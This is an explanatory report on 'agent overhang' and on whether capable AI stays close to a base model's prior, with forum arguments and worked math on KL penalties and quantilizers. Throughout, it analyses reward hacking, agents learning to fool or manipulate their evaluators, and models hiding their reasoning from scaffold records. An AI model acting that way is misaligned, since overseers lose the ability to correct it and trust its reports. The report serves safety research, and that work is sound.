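# Agent overhang, and whether AGI will be built by staying close to a base model

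## The argument and the terms it uses

Agent overhang is ability that an AI model already has and that would quickly become usable once the model could plan and act well. The term is used in a debate about how developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as predictors of text. Some people in the debate hope that very capable AI could stay close to what such a predictor learned from human writing, and that this would make it safer. The argument examined here is that developers will instead turn predictors into agents, that this change may quickly make a great deal of ability usable, and that people may then be unable to reliably correct a system that can manipulate those who grade it.

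The parts of this argument come from forum posts and their comments, mostly from 2023 and 2024. The argument has no founding text or single author, and a writer who accepts one part may well reject another.

### From next-word prediction to a prior

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, they train a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or complete tasks. Everything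 developers do to the weights afterwards is called post-training.

Predicting text well takes considerable skill. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution. A model needs the procedure for long multiplication to continue it correctly. To continue a quarrel on a web forum, it needs some representation of the people quarrelling, including their aims and tempers. Marks and colleagues call such a represented character a persona.

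What a base model computes is a list of probabilities. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a number, with all the numbers adding up to 1. Software draws one token according to those numbers, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage follows by multiplication. If x is the text so far and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the continuation, then

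P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

If a continuation's three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is their product, 0.36. The model therefore implicitly assigns a probability to every possible continuation of x, sensible or not.

Statisticians use the word prior for the probabilities someone holds before new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the revision. For two candidates A and B,

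odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B).

A base model's probabilities can serve as the prior, and whatever developers bring to the model later, such as an instruction, a stated preference or a reward, is then the evidence. *Simulators* (2022), an influential essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes the goal of pre-training in these terms, as ideal Bayesian inference over the prior of the training data. A comment under the forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* extends this reading to some later training, where feedback would only select a conditional distribution that the predictor already contains. It is an open question how far this extension holds. Marks and colleagues consider the view that all such training amounts to conditioning, and find it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

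### One bug, three uses of a model

Suppose a short program computes the average of a list of numbers and crashes when the list is empty, because it divides by zero. A programmer wants a repair. (Both the task and the numbers attached to it below are inventions for illustration.)

The simplest approach is to prompt the base model. If the programmer only pastes in the broken function, the model may not repair it, because a base model continues documents and many documents would go on to the next function. This tendency can survive post-training. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it produced the closing lines of a notebook file in which that sentence could have been one field. To get a repair, the programmer has to write the opening of a document whose likely continuation is a good repair, such as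 a bug report followed by a heading for the corrected code. Askell and colleagues made a rudimentary assistant this way in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Prompting doesn't change the weights, but it can leave ability unused, because a model that can write good code will often write mediocre code when that is the likelier continuation.

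A scaffold goes further by surrounding the model with ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. For example, if the goal is to fix a program, the scaffold puts that goal and a list of available tools into the prompt. The model outputs a command to run the program's tests, and the scaffold executes the command, pastes the error message into the prompt and calls the model again. The next outputs might open the file and then edit it, and the loop continues until the tests pass or the budget runs out. The weights are still those of the base model, but the model and scaffold together pursue a goal over many steps by choosing actions and reacting to their results. From here on, "agent" means a system that does this.

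Writers on the subject distinguish agency from intelligence. The forum post *The agency overhang*, written in the months after GPT-4's release, defines agency as the ability to generate and carry out complex plans, and calls a system more agentic when its plans can be more complex and have more steps. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring agency by how rigid a system's preferences are across tasks, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal past obstacles. A model could do very well on examinations and score low on all three. Conjecture argues that the same base model can produce a character with one goal and then a character with the opposite goal, so the goals belong to the characters and there is little reason to ascribe any of them to the model.

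Unlike the model's other uses, reinforcement learning (RL) changes its weights. Developers have the model attempt the repair many times, give each attempt a score, called the reward, and adjust the weights so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. For code, an automatic test can supply the reward. For a task without a test, people compare outputs, and their preferences supply it. The person or model whose judgement determines the reward is called the evaluator, a term that also covers whoever judges whether a system is fit for release.

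RL reinforces whatever scored well. An attempt that adds a check for empty lists passes the test, but so does one that detects the test's particular input and returns the expected answer without fixing the program. Researchers call the second approach reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

Developers usually combine these methods. A typical coding agent is a model trained with a good deal of RL and run in a scaffold with a prompt.

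### A prior as starting point and a prior as constraint

"Using a strong prior" can mean two things, and much of the dispute depends on which one a writer means. The labels below are specific to this report.

A prior can be a starting point, meaning that further training begins from the base model's weights and may then move any distance from them. It can also be a constraint, in which case developers keep the system close to the base model's behaviour throughout, even where this lowers the reward. Under a very strong prior in this second sense, reward can hardly change the system's behaviour.

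In the bug example, suppose the base model is 200 times as likely to make the honest repair as to use the trick that fools the test, but the trick scores slightly better in training because honest repairs sometimes contain slips. If developers let reward change these odds by at most a factor of ten, the honest repair remains at least 20 times as likely as the trick. If they set no cap, and each round of training doubles the odds in the trick's favour, the trick is more likely after eight rounds (2⁸ is 256). Both projects began from the same base model, but only the capped one still gets much protection from it.

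Marks and colleagues report a small experiment that shows this movement. They wrote a message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless probability exercise (heads) and a script for poisoning a city's water supply (tails), and stopped just before the result. After post-training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants of the set-up, its base model typically gave each side a probability of about half. Post-training had changed the model's predictions even in text that the assistant was not supposed to be writing.

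Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made a much larger measurement in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and checked how much probability various models gave to the participants' answers. Base models predicted the answers better than their post-trained counterparts in almost every direct comparison. In the Qwen family, the average gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small, and they concern resemblance to experimental subjects rather than safety. Further training does not always reduce the resemblance. Centaur, which was further trained on human responses from such experiments, predicted people better than its base model did on tasks it had not seen. Whether training increases or reduces the resemblance seems to depend on what the training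 rewards.

To use prior as constraint precisely, one has to say what the system stays close to and how to measure the distance. The usual tool is the KL penalty, which penalizes a model during RL for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. That reference is often not the base model. According to RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, part of an online textbook, it is most often a model already trained to follow instructions, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from RL itself. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* adds that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to enhance learning, but that with large-scale tool use they have returned to a different kind of limit, on drift from the distribution that generated the training attempts. Even if each update stays close to the previous model, many updates together can move the model far from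 where it started.

It is also unclear what the distance from the base model should cover. The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* asks whether current models avoid bizarre solutions because the probabilities of their actions have changed only slightly, but concedes that small changes in the probabilities of outcomes are what we would really want. A reply to the post doubts that the penalty restrains long-term plans at all. It suggests that the penalty mostly keeps sentences fluent, so a model could still reach an egregious hack while writing well. Scaffolds add to the difficulty, because a base model inside one can be an agent even though its weights are unchanged and it satisfies any limit on distance in weights or next-token probabilities.

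### The six steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Base models hold much ability and largely human-like habits.** Controlled experiments bear on this, chiefly those that compare a base model with its post-trained version, or with people, on the same tasks.

2. **A system kept close to its base model might be safer.** Here "close" has the constraining sense. Formal results can show what a given limit on distance guarantees, and experiments can test whether the habits that survive are benign ones. Human writing contains plenty of deceit, so human-like and safe are separate claims.

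3. **Agents are worth more than predictors, so developers will make models into agents.** This began as a forecast about incentives. Conjecture called agents "powerful and economically productive" in 2022, and Boddy and Joseph report that even the proponents of "Scientist AI", a design for capable AI without agency, expect work on agents to continue. The record of what companies have since built is now the better evidence.

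4. **The change may release ability quickly.** *The agency overhang* allows for a sudden jump during training or a smoother rise over weeks or months, by way of scaffolds, further training or both; *LLMs as a planning overhang* has a rival account, in which goal-directed agents consult planners that are not agents themselves. Tests of one model with and without a scaffold or RL bear on the size of the release, and the dated record of successive systems on its speed.

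5. **Agents rewarded by human judgement may learn to manipulate it.** Misleading the evaluator is reward hacking with a person in the place of the test. The evidence consists of theory about what such a reward favours, and of experiments that train models against evaluators who can make mistakes.

6. **Correction that relies on that judgement may then fail.** A system is correctable if developers can notice a fault, stop or retrain the system, and have the repair hold. ("Corrigible", a stronger word, adds that the system does not resist.) Theory, attempts to repair models with known faults, and incidents outside the laboratory all bear on this step.

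The steps can fail separately. If step 4 is wrong and agents improve slowly and visibly, steps 5 and 6 still apply to any agent whose evaluator can be fooled. Step 2 could be true but make no practical difference if developers start from the base model and then train well past the point where closeness to it gives any protection. Steps 4 to 6 are also claims about what may happen. One good experiment can establish that a model can learn to mislead its evaluator, but how often this happens in the systems companies deploy is harder to determine from outside those companies.

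## Written arguments that predictors will be turned into agents

Writers who use the word "overhang" disagree about what a model has in excess. They also draw opposite conclusions about what to do.

### Four accounts of the overhang

*The agency overhang*, which was online by late April 2023, describes the gap as one between the model's own abilities. GPT-4 could match or beat people on many tasks that a person finishes quickly, but it was bad at carrying out long plans. According to the post, the danger does not depend on how developers close that gap. Safety tests of the bare model therefore cannot show that it is safe in a scaffold somebody writes later.

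In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano defended his earlier work on RLHF, which is RL with a reward based on human judgements. He argued that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate models for longer, so progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. Later that year, he similarly argued that if companies spend billions of dollars on larger language models and only millions on agents, a small further investment in agents could greatly improve overall performance. He called this neglected opportunity "dry tinder" because investment will rush in as the incentives grow.

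A commenter in a forum discussion suggested that the many hobby projects of 2023 might have used up this opportunity. The reply was that almost none of the projects had worked and that few people had put serious effort into memory or planning for them, which would mean the overhang was still there in full.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* (2024) argues that language models already plan and forecast better than many people do, but don't pursue goals. The post compares this with a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates before anyone has the software to exploit it. As a result, people lose a period of warning. The first goal-seeking agents might have been about as effective as an unremarkable person, but an agent that can get forecasts and plans from a language model starts out much stronger. A comment under the post gives the example of a research advance that lifts language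 models from slightly worse than people at planning to slightly better. An agent with no other planner would gain the model's full planning ability, whereas people would gain only the small improvement over what they could already do.

Anton Zheltoukhov's research proposal, published in November 2024, defines the gap as the difference between what current evaluations of a model show and the best performance achievable from the same weights with better prompts and scaffolds. If the gap is large, developers can train out only the dangerous behaviour they have found. The project's first question is whether the gap is in fact large. Zheltoukhov proposed to test this by checking whether narrow, specialised prompts and scaffolds could beat the best general-purpose results on particular tasks.

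These are four different quantities. Better planning by the model would shrink the gap in *The agency overhang*, where weak planning holds the model back, but widen the gap in *LLMs as a planning overhang*, where a later agent exploits the model's good planning. Christiano's gap could close through ordinary investment. Zheltoukhov's could be large for a model that nobody uses as an agent, if a cleverer prompt raises its exam score. An experiment that adds a scaffold to a fixed model therefore measures Zheltoukhov's gap fairly directly and the other three only in part.

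### The pull from tool to agent

The argument that people will add agency predates ChatGPT, and much of it replies to Holden Karnofsky, who from 2011 defended "tool AI". In his description, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then shows the user its calculation, as Google Maps shows a route, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought the tool could be extraordinarily useful and far safer. But if the two differ only in the last step, anyone who has the tool is very close to having the agent.

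Language models made that last step easy to add. *The agency overhang* points out that programmers built scaffolds such as AutoGPT to work with any base model, and that people were soon using AutoGPT to try to improve its own scaffold. Christiano was more cautious about the same projects. He thought that such tools caught on before they worked in practice, and that several people had invented them independently. Loops are easy to write, so many people will try them, but the results may not be any good.

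Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tool AIs on both economics and intelligence. The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a human check takes a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed.

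The incentive to remove the person also grows as the machine improves. If a process takes 50 seconds of human checking and 50 seconds of computation, dropping the check makes it twice as fast. If the computation becomes ten times faster, the process takes 55 seconds with the check and 5 without it, so dropping the check makes it eleven times as fast. Gwern adds that the check may stop being useful anyway, and gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

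Gwern offers a short proof for the argument about intelligence. An agent can always refrain from acting, in which case it is a tool. So the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, and does better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and a long enough future to make up for what it loses by exploring. It also compares the best possible systems, whereas developers must choose between systems they can train within a budget. Gwern concedes that RL is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

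Actions can make learning more efficient, sometimes much more. Suppose an unknown point on a line separates two classes of examples, and a learner wants to locate it to within an error ε. The number of labeled examples it needs grows roughly as 1/ε if they are chosen at random. A learner that can choose which example to have labeled next can halve the remaining interval each time, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an error of 1%, that is about 7 labeled examples instead of about 100, ignoring constant factors.

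However, Gwern uses "agency" far more broadly than most people in the debate. His examples include a network that chooses which part of its input to attend to, and software that selects training data. A text predictor trained on well-chosen data is still a text predictor. These examples support using decision-making methods to build AI, but they are only weak evidence about whether the finished system will pursue goals in the world.

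AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, is a more relevant example. It first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. The extra strength came from exploring positions absent from the human games. A developer who saw the same pattern in language models would have a reason to train well past the base model, and that training would threaten the model's human prior more than any scaffold would.

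Two further arguments don't depend on a deliberate decision to build an agent. *Tools want to become agents* imagines an owner asking a tool for the best plan that uses the owner's available resources. The tool is one of those resources and may be the most capable, so the best plan could well be to use it as an agent. The owner would still have to accept the plan. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories want agents for a commercial reason, because users want them. It also claims that models become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants that. If so, a company that sold only tools might still end up with something like an agent. This claim needs evidence from training, since demand for agents can't establish it.

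### From somebody to the leading developers

A forum post from the AutoGPT period gives the basic argument. However skilled a predictor is, some tasks will be easier if it is run in an agent loop. A world of pure predictors would therefore require persuading everyone who could add the loop not to do so. Somebody will build agents, so safety plans should allow for them.

The claim that somebody will turn a predictor into an agent is a good argument about misuse. According to *The agency overhang*, within a day of AutoGPT's release someone had instructed it to cause as much destruction as possible. But one careless person is enough to make the claim true, and the form AGI takes depends mostly on the few developers who can train the most capable models. A hobbyist's agent built on an old model is weak evidence of what those developers will choose.

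A critic who replied to Gwern agreed that agents would be built and would be useful, but argued that static prediction would still supply most of the intelligence. He called the pre-trained predictor an "intelligence forklift" and estimated that it took 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5, with a light adapter added to make a chatbot. If that is roughly right, the company with the best predictor could also build the best agent for little extra money, and would have little reason to leave the profits to others. The same ratio suggests that a leading agent might be a predictor with a thin layer added, which is close to what advocates of a strong prior hope for. The estimate concerns a model from 2022, and the predictor's share would be lower for a developer who spent far more on RL.

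Competition also pushes leading developers towards agents, but not necessarily agents with ambitions beyond an assigned role. In one interview on the subject, the speaker imagines hiring a wedding planner. The client wants the planner to choose flowers and music, but not to repair family quarrels so that the seating works better. Buyers may likewise want an agent that stays within its role and pay nothing extra for wider ambitions. Eric Drexler went further in a 2019 report, which Gwern lists as the opposing view, and argued that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but insists that the competitive pressure to build them would remain.

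Governments could forbid turning predictors into agents. A commenter under *LLMs as a planning overhang* notes that geneticists would presumably love to experiment with cloning, yet there are noticeably few clones. The comparison shows that restraint is possible, but it is weaker evidence that restraint will happen with agents, because cloning never offered developers as much revenue as agents might.

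Leading developers will probably build agents of some kind, because predictors are easy to turn into agents and demand for agents is strong. These reasons don't show whether those agents will be base models run in a loop or models that RL has moved far from the base model's prior.

### What a day of acceleration is worth

If agents are coming anyway, it might be better to have them early, while the models inside them are weak. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day now, through better agents, would slow later progress by half a day, because investors would find fewer easy improvements left. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day once AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much for safety work as a day now, since researchers would have more realistic systems to study.

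Let s be the fraction of a day that comes back, and v the value of a later day measured in present days. The net value of one day of acceleration is then

−1 + s × v.

With s = 0.5 and v = 2 this is −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the acceleration neither helps nor harms. At s = 0 nothing is regained, so the result is −1, a full day lost. At s = 0.9 the result is −1 + 0.9 × 2 = +0.8. The range Christiano found plausible therefore runs from clearly bad to clearly good. The table also shows results for a lower and a higher value of v.

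| Fraction of a day returned (s) | Later day worth the same (v = 1) | Worth twice as much (v = 2) | Worth four times as much (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Acceleration breaks even when s = 1/v, where s is the number of days by which progress slows later for each day it is accelerated now, and v is the value of a day's delay later relative to a day's delay now. If s is zero, acceleration isn't worthwhile however large v is, so the argument depends on whether early work on agents replaces later work. Christiano reasons that it does so most in neglected areas, where spending can still grow quickly. For AI progress as a whole, he sets the average s at zero, because accelerating everything by a day brings the end point forward by a day. He also mentions the opposing view that progress has momentum, so that early acceleration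 causes more acceleration later and s is negative. He thinks the past decade of AI points the other way, but says he has not worked the question through.

The calculation leaves out whether agents are a safer or more dangerous kind of AI. Christiano thought agents made from language models were unusually safe, which raised his tentative overall guess above zero. He was still hesitant to accelerate them deliberately, and he strongly discouraged anyone from doing so as a way to improve safety, because companies would pursue the same improvements anyway.

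### Opposed remedies

*The agency overhang* recommends that developers stop training more powerful language models, because each larger model adds to the abilities that a later breakthrough in planning would make available to agents. Meanwhile, researchers would study agency in weak models such as GPT-3, and move to larger ones only after showing that they understood how the agents' goals form. The post rejects rushing to build agents as a way to use up the overhang.

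Christiano objects that part of the delay from slowing down will not last. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* argues that if people do manage to slow scaling, it will later speed up, starting from a lower level of spending. But Christiano also wrote that if existing models could already transform the world given the right agent design, the most important thing would be to notice this and slow progress past GPT-4, which brings him closer to the post's author. Much of their disagreement is thus about how large the overhang was in 2023.

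*LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests the reverse policy, which is to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planners. It assumes that researchers will build agents whatever anyone recommends, so agents should arrive before the planners they could use become too strong. A commenter objected that people who lead the way towards dangerous AI can't expect everyone else to stop when they do. The author replied that the proposal was about the relative speed of the two kinds of work. That answers part of the objection, but the plan would only speed up agents unless someone also slowed work on planners, which are commercially valuable in their own right.

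*The agency overhang* advises researchers not to publish results about what agents can do, but Christiano wanted evaluators to share far more, including transcripts and some details of agent design. He argued that developers take too few precautions when they underestimate their systems, and that governments respond mainly to demonstrated capabilities. He also thought published findings would mostly inform outsiders, because people who work with models every day already have a sense of what the models can do. He estimated that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from the resulting acceleration, but called this a wild guess.

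A commenter on Christiano's post proposed asking what people would have tried anyway, a test that does not need such a number. If users are about to give a new model a crude loop and a destructive goal, evaluators lose little by trying it earlier under controlled conditions. But evaluators may create the danger they meant to measure if they build a much better agent than users would have built. The test is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody knows what thousands of programmers will attempt.

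Another proposal is to prohibit agents that maximise a goal and to use language models in scaffolds instead. The commenter who made the comparison with cloning thought these "agentic-but-not-really" systems could satisfy demand without risky research into more coherent agents. But such a system is still an agent in this report's sense, and *The agency overhang* counts it among the dangers. The proposal works only if regulators can distinguish permitted scaffolds from forbidden maximisers, and if the source of a system's agency affects its safety.

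### Agency from a scaffold or from training

An essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 describes three possible sources of agency. A model may imitate an agent it has learned about from text. Training may select for agency because agents score well on the task. A programmer may also write agency into a scaffold, with an explicit goal and plans passed from one model call to the next. The essay argues that the scaffold is preferable because people can read the plans and edit the goal. It warns about combining these sources, since a model that has acquired goals in training might misrepresent its thinking in the text the scaffold records.

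Christiano gave further reasons for the same preference. A system like AutoGPT takes steps that a person would rate highly, and the model's guess about what people would do informs each one. Also, if good scaffolds make agents more capable, developers can reach a given level of ability with weaker models, which are less likely to conceal aims of their own. The first reason is the most direct link between agents and the hope for a strong prior, because the prior constrains each action even though the whole system pursues a goal.

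The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the case for what they call language agents, which keep their goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in a file and call a language model to interpret them. They contrast these agents with an RL system trained on a boat-racing game, which received points for hitting targets along the course and learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over. They argue that a language agent told to try to win the race would have no reason to do this, because the language model would interpret the instruction as people ordinarily mean it.

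They then estimate how much this could matter, starting from Joseph Carlsmith's earlier estimate of the chance that AGI leads to an existential catastrophe through loss of control. His estimate multiplies four conditional probabilities: 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. If language agents divide the first and third probabilities by ten and halve the second, the product falls about 200-fold, to 0.05%. On more modest assumptions, where the first and third halve and the second falls by a quarter, it falls about 5-fold, to 1.9%. The inputs are judgements, not experimental results, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on how a phrase like "very substantially" is interpreted.

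The estimates also rest on assumptions about the agent that training could make false. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that the language model would secretly pursue its own aims, partly because nobody tells it that its outputs drive an agent and because its weights stay fixed while the agent runs. But training the model on the agent's tasks gives it information about its role and changes its weights in response to the results. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that developers will have an incentive to invest in RL if language agents underperform RL agents, and they suggest confining RL to modules for narrow skills.

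In a 2023 article, Drexler proposes limiting agency by dividing the work. In his role architectures, separate calls to language models propose plans, criticise them, explain them to the people who make the choices, and carry out the approved parts. Each call has a limited task with specified inputs and permitted actions, and the system carries out a plan in small stages that people can review, so that one bad output does little harm. By default, each call starts without memory of the others, which makes it harder for a persistent aim to develop.

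Drexler argues that a developer could keep all these roles even if a single model could do everything. That model could help design the roles and fill all of them, with little more needed than different prompts. He rejects an appeal to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods using more computation have repeatedly beaten hand-built AI. In his view, the lesson is about how developers build and train models, and doesn't mean that every application must have a simple workflow. This is a fair defence of the design's feasibility, but competitors might still remove the human choices, and Gwern's argument about slow human steps applies fully there.

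A commenter on Christiano's post made the most direct challenge to the preference for scaffolds. He saw little evidence that breaking a task into human-readable parts worked better than good prompting. He expected the fastest route to capable agents to be end-to-end RL, in which developers reward the final result of a long task and let the model work out the steps. He thought such agents would be hard to audit and among the worst for alignment. Another commenter replied with the example of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code. Its creators had removed parts of the scaffold one at a time and found that the parts mattered. The first commenter accepted the example but suspected that a company such as OpenAI would solve the same problem mostly with RL and a simpler scaffold.

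Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference, probably smaller than that of RLHF. He offered to bet instead that the gaps would widen between a model's immediate answers, its answers after written reasoning, and its answers with tools. The two forecasts are partly compatible, because RL can train a model to reason and use tools, which is roughly what developers of reasoning models later did.

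In a reply in the same thread, a defender of the scaffold approach guessed that written reasoning alone would probably not be competitive enough. They proposed using scaffolds to improve performance and then training the results back into the model, rewarding good individual steps where possible. This plan would also move agency from the scaffold into the model.

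## Formal results on staying close to a base model

In the earlier bug example, a cap on how far reward could shift the odds kept the honest repair more likely than the trick. Developers more often use a KL penalty, which changes the base model's probabilities according to an exact formula. We can use this formula to calculate how much a strong prior protects against a faulty reward and how much useful learning it prevents.

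### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a fixed prompt, let p₀(x) be the probability that the base model gives to a complete output x, and p(x) the probability after RL. The KL divergence between the two is

D(p‖p₀) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p₀(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero if the two models agree exactly, and large if the new model often produces outputs that the base model would rarely produce. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, if the base model gives some answer one chance in 10,000, a model that always gives that answer is ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, away from it.

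With a reward r(x) and a penalty of strength b, training tries to maximise

J(p) = Σ p(x) r(x) − b D(p‖p₀).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that a model needs the second term even if the reward is perfect. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, so a model rewarded for good poems would write the same poem every time.

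To find the optimum, consider the distribution

p*(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = b ln[p*(x)/p₀(x)] + b ln Z. If we substitute this for the reward in J, the terms in p₀ cancel and leave

J(p) = b ln Z − b D(p‖p*).

The first term doesn't depend on p. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is largest when p equals p*. The new probability of an output is therefore proportional to its base probability times exp(reward / b).

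For two outputs A and B, Z drops out:

p*(A)/p*(B) = p₀(A)/p₀(B) × exp[(r(A) − r(B))/b].

This has the same form as Bayes' rule for odds. The base model gives the prior odds, and the exponential takes the place of the likelihood ratio. Korbak and colleagues make the comparison exact by treating exp(r/b) as the probability that an output is acceptable, which requires rewards of zero or less. For example, if b = 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a passage is inoffensive, the optimal model writes what the base model would write given that the passage is inoffensive. *GARDO* (2025), which applies the ratio to image generators, notes that if the reward is higher for the worse of two outputs and the reference model is equally likely to produce either, the trained model will be more likely to produce the worse one.

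The size of b determines how much the evidence counts. When b is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every pair of outputs, so reward hardly changes the odds, as with a very strong prior. As b approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the output with the highest reward, however unlikely it was at first. If rewards differ by at most R, the odds between any two outputs change by at most a factor of exp(R/b). A developer who wants to cap the change at a factor of ten therefore needs b to be at least R/ln 10, or about 0.43R.

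Actual training may not reach this optimum. The network may be unable to represent it, and developers can also keep a model close by other means, such as stopping when the distance reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, expresses doubt that the exact Bayesian result holds for these other methods. It also cites experiments in which an explicit penalty increased the reward a model earned at a given distance from its starting point, but didn't increase what the reward was meant to measure. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model trained with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 hacked the reward from an AI judge about as much as it did with no penalty. The effect of a given weight depends on the scale of the rewards, so the result doesn't rule out that a much stronger penalty would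 have helped.

### What the protection costs

In an invented example, a base model can answer a request in three ways. It produces ordinary work with probability 0.90, excellent work with probability 0.0999, and work that fools the evaluator with probability 0.0001. The rewards are 0.5, 1 and 2. At b = 1, the formula multiplies the base probabilities by e^0.5, e^1 and e^2, which gives 1.484, 0.272 and 0.0007. Dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of 84.5%, 15.5% and 0.04%.

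The table repeats the calculation for weaker penalties. Its last two columns give the average real value of the outputs, assuming ordinary work is worth 0.5 and excellent work 1. Work that fools the evaluator is worth 0 in the first of these columns and −10 in the second, where it does damage.

| Penalty | Ordinary | Excellent | Fools the evaluator | Average reward | Real value if fooling is worth 0 | Real value if fooling is worth −10 |
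|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| b = 1 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0.04% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| b = 0.2 | 39% | 53% | 8% | 0.88 | 0.73 | −0.06 |
| b = 0.1 | 0.3% | 4% | 95% | 1.95 | 0.04 | −9.50 |

At b = 1 the model is safe but hardly more useful than the base model. Loosening the penalty to b = 0.2 makes excellent work five times as common as it was at the start, but the deceptive output becomes about 800 times as common. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage the deceptive output does. The developer can't tell from the average reward, which increases with every row of the table.

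Making the base model less prone to deception only modestly reduces the penalty needed. The deceptive output overtakes the excellent one when b falls below 1/ln 999, or about 0.145. If the base model were ten times less likely to produce the deceptive output, this threshold would fall to about 0.109, which would let the developer weaken the penalty by only about a quarter.

Checking the reward on ordinary samples may not reveal the problem either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two reasonable outputs, each with probability 0.49, and a bad one with probability 0.02 that triggers a spurious part of the reward. Reward and real quality are positively correlated over the base model's outputs, so the reward looks informative, but strong optimisation still moves probability to the bad output.

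Experiments confirm that the penalty can prevent a good deal of useful learning. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training in which a checker accepts correct answers along with some hacks. In one setting, training without a strong penalty made hacks rarer among the accepted answers than they were for the base model. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other settings, plain gradient descent replaced correct answers with hacks entirely, and a pull back towards the base model would help there. The penalty preserves the base model's mix of correct answers and hacks among accepted answers, so it helps only if training would have made that mix worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) likewise finds analytically that staying close to a reference model limits how far the probability of a hack can move, but not whether it rises or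 falls.

### Quantilizers

A KL penalty lets an output's probability grow with its reward, so a large enough error in the reward can overcome almost any prior. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which avoids this weakness. It sorts the base distribution's outputs by expected reward and picks at random from the best fraction q. With q = 0.01, a program could generate 1,000 answers from a base model, score them and return one of the top ten at random.

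The guarantee takes two lines to prove. Each output either drops out or becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before, so p(x) ≤ p₀(x)/q. If h(x) is the harm that an output does, and harm is never negative, then

Σ p(x) h(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ p₀(x) h(x).

Expected harm therefore rises by at most a factor of 1/q. With q = 0.01, a harm that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution has at most a one-in-10,000 chance under the quantilizer. The reward doesn't appear in the proof, so the bound holds however wrong the reward is.

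In the three-output example, the best tenth of the base distribution consists of all the excellent work and all the deceptive work. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would return excellent work 99.9% of the time and deceptive work 0.1% of the time, which is better than any row of the table. Only the ranking by reward matters, so the deceptive output would be no more likely if its reward were two million instead of two. But the advantage disappears if q is too small, and at q = 0.0001 the quantilizer would always return deceptive work.

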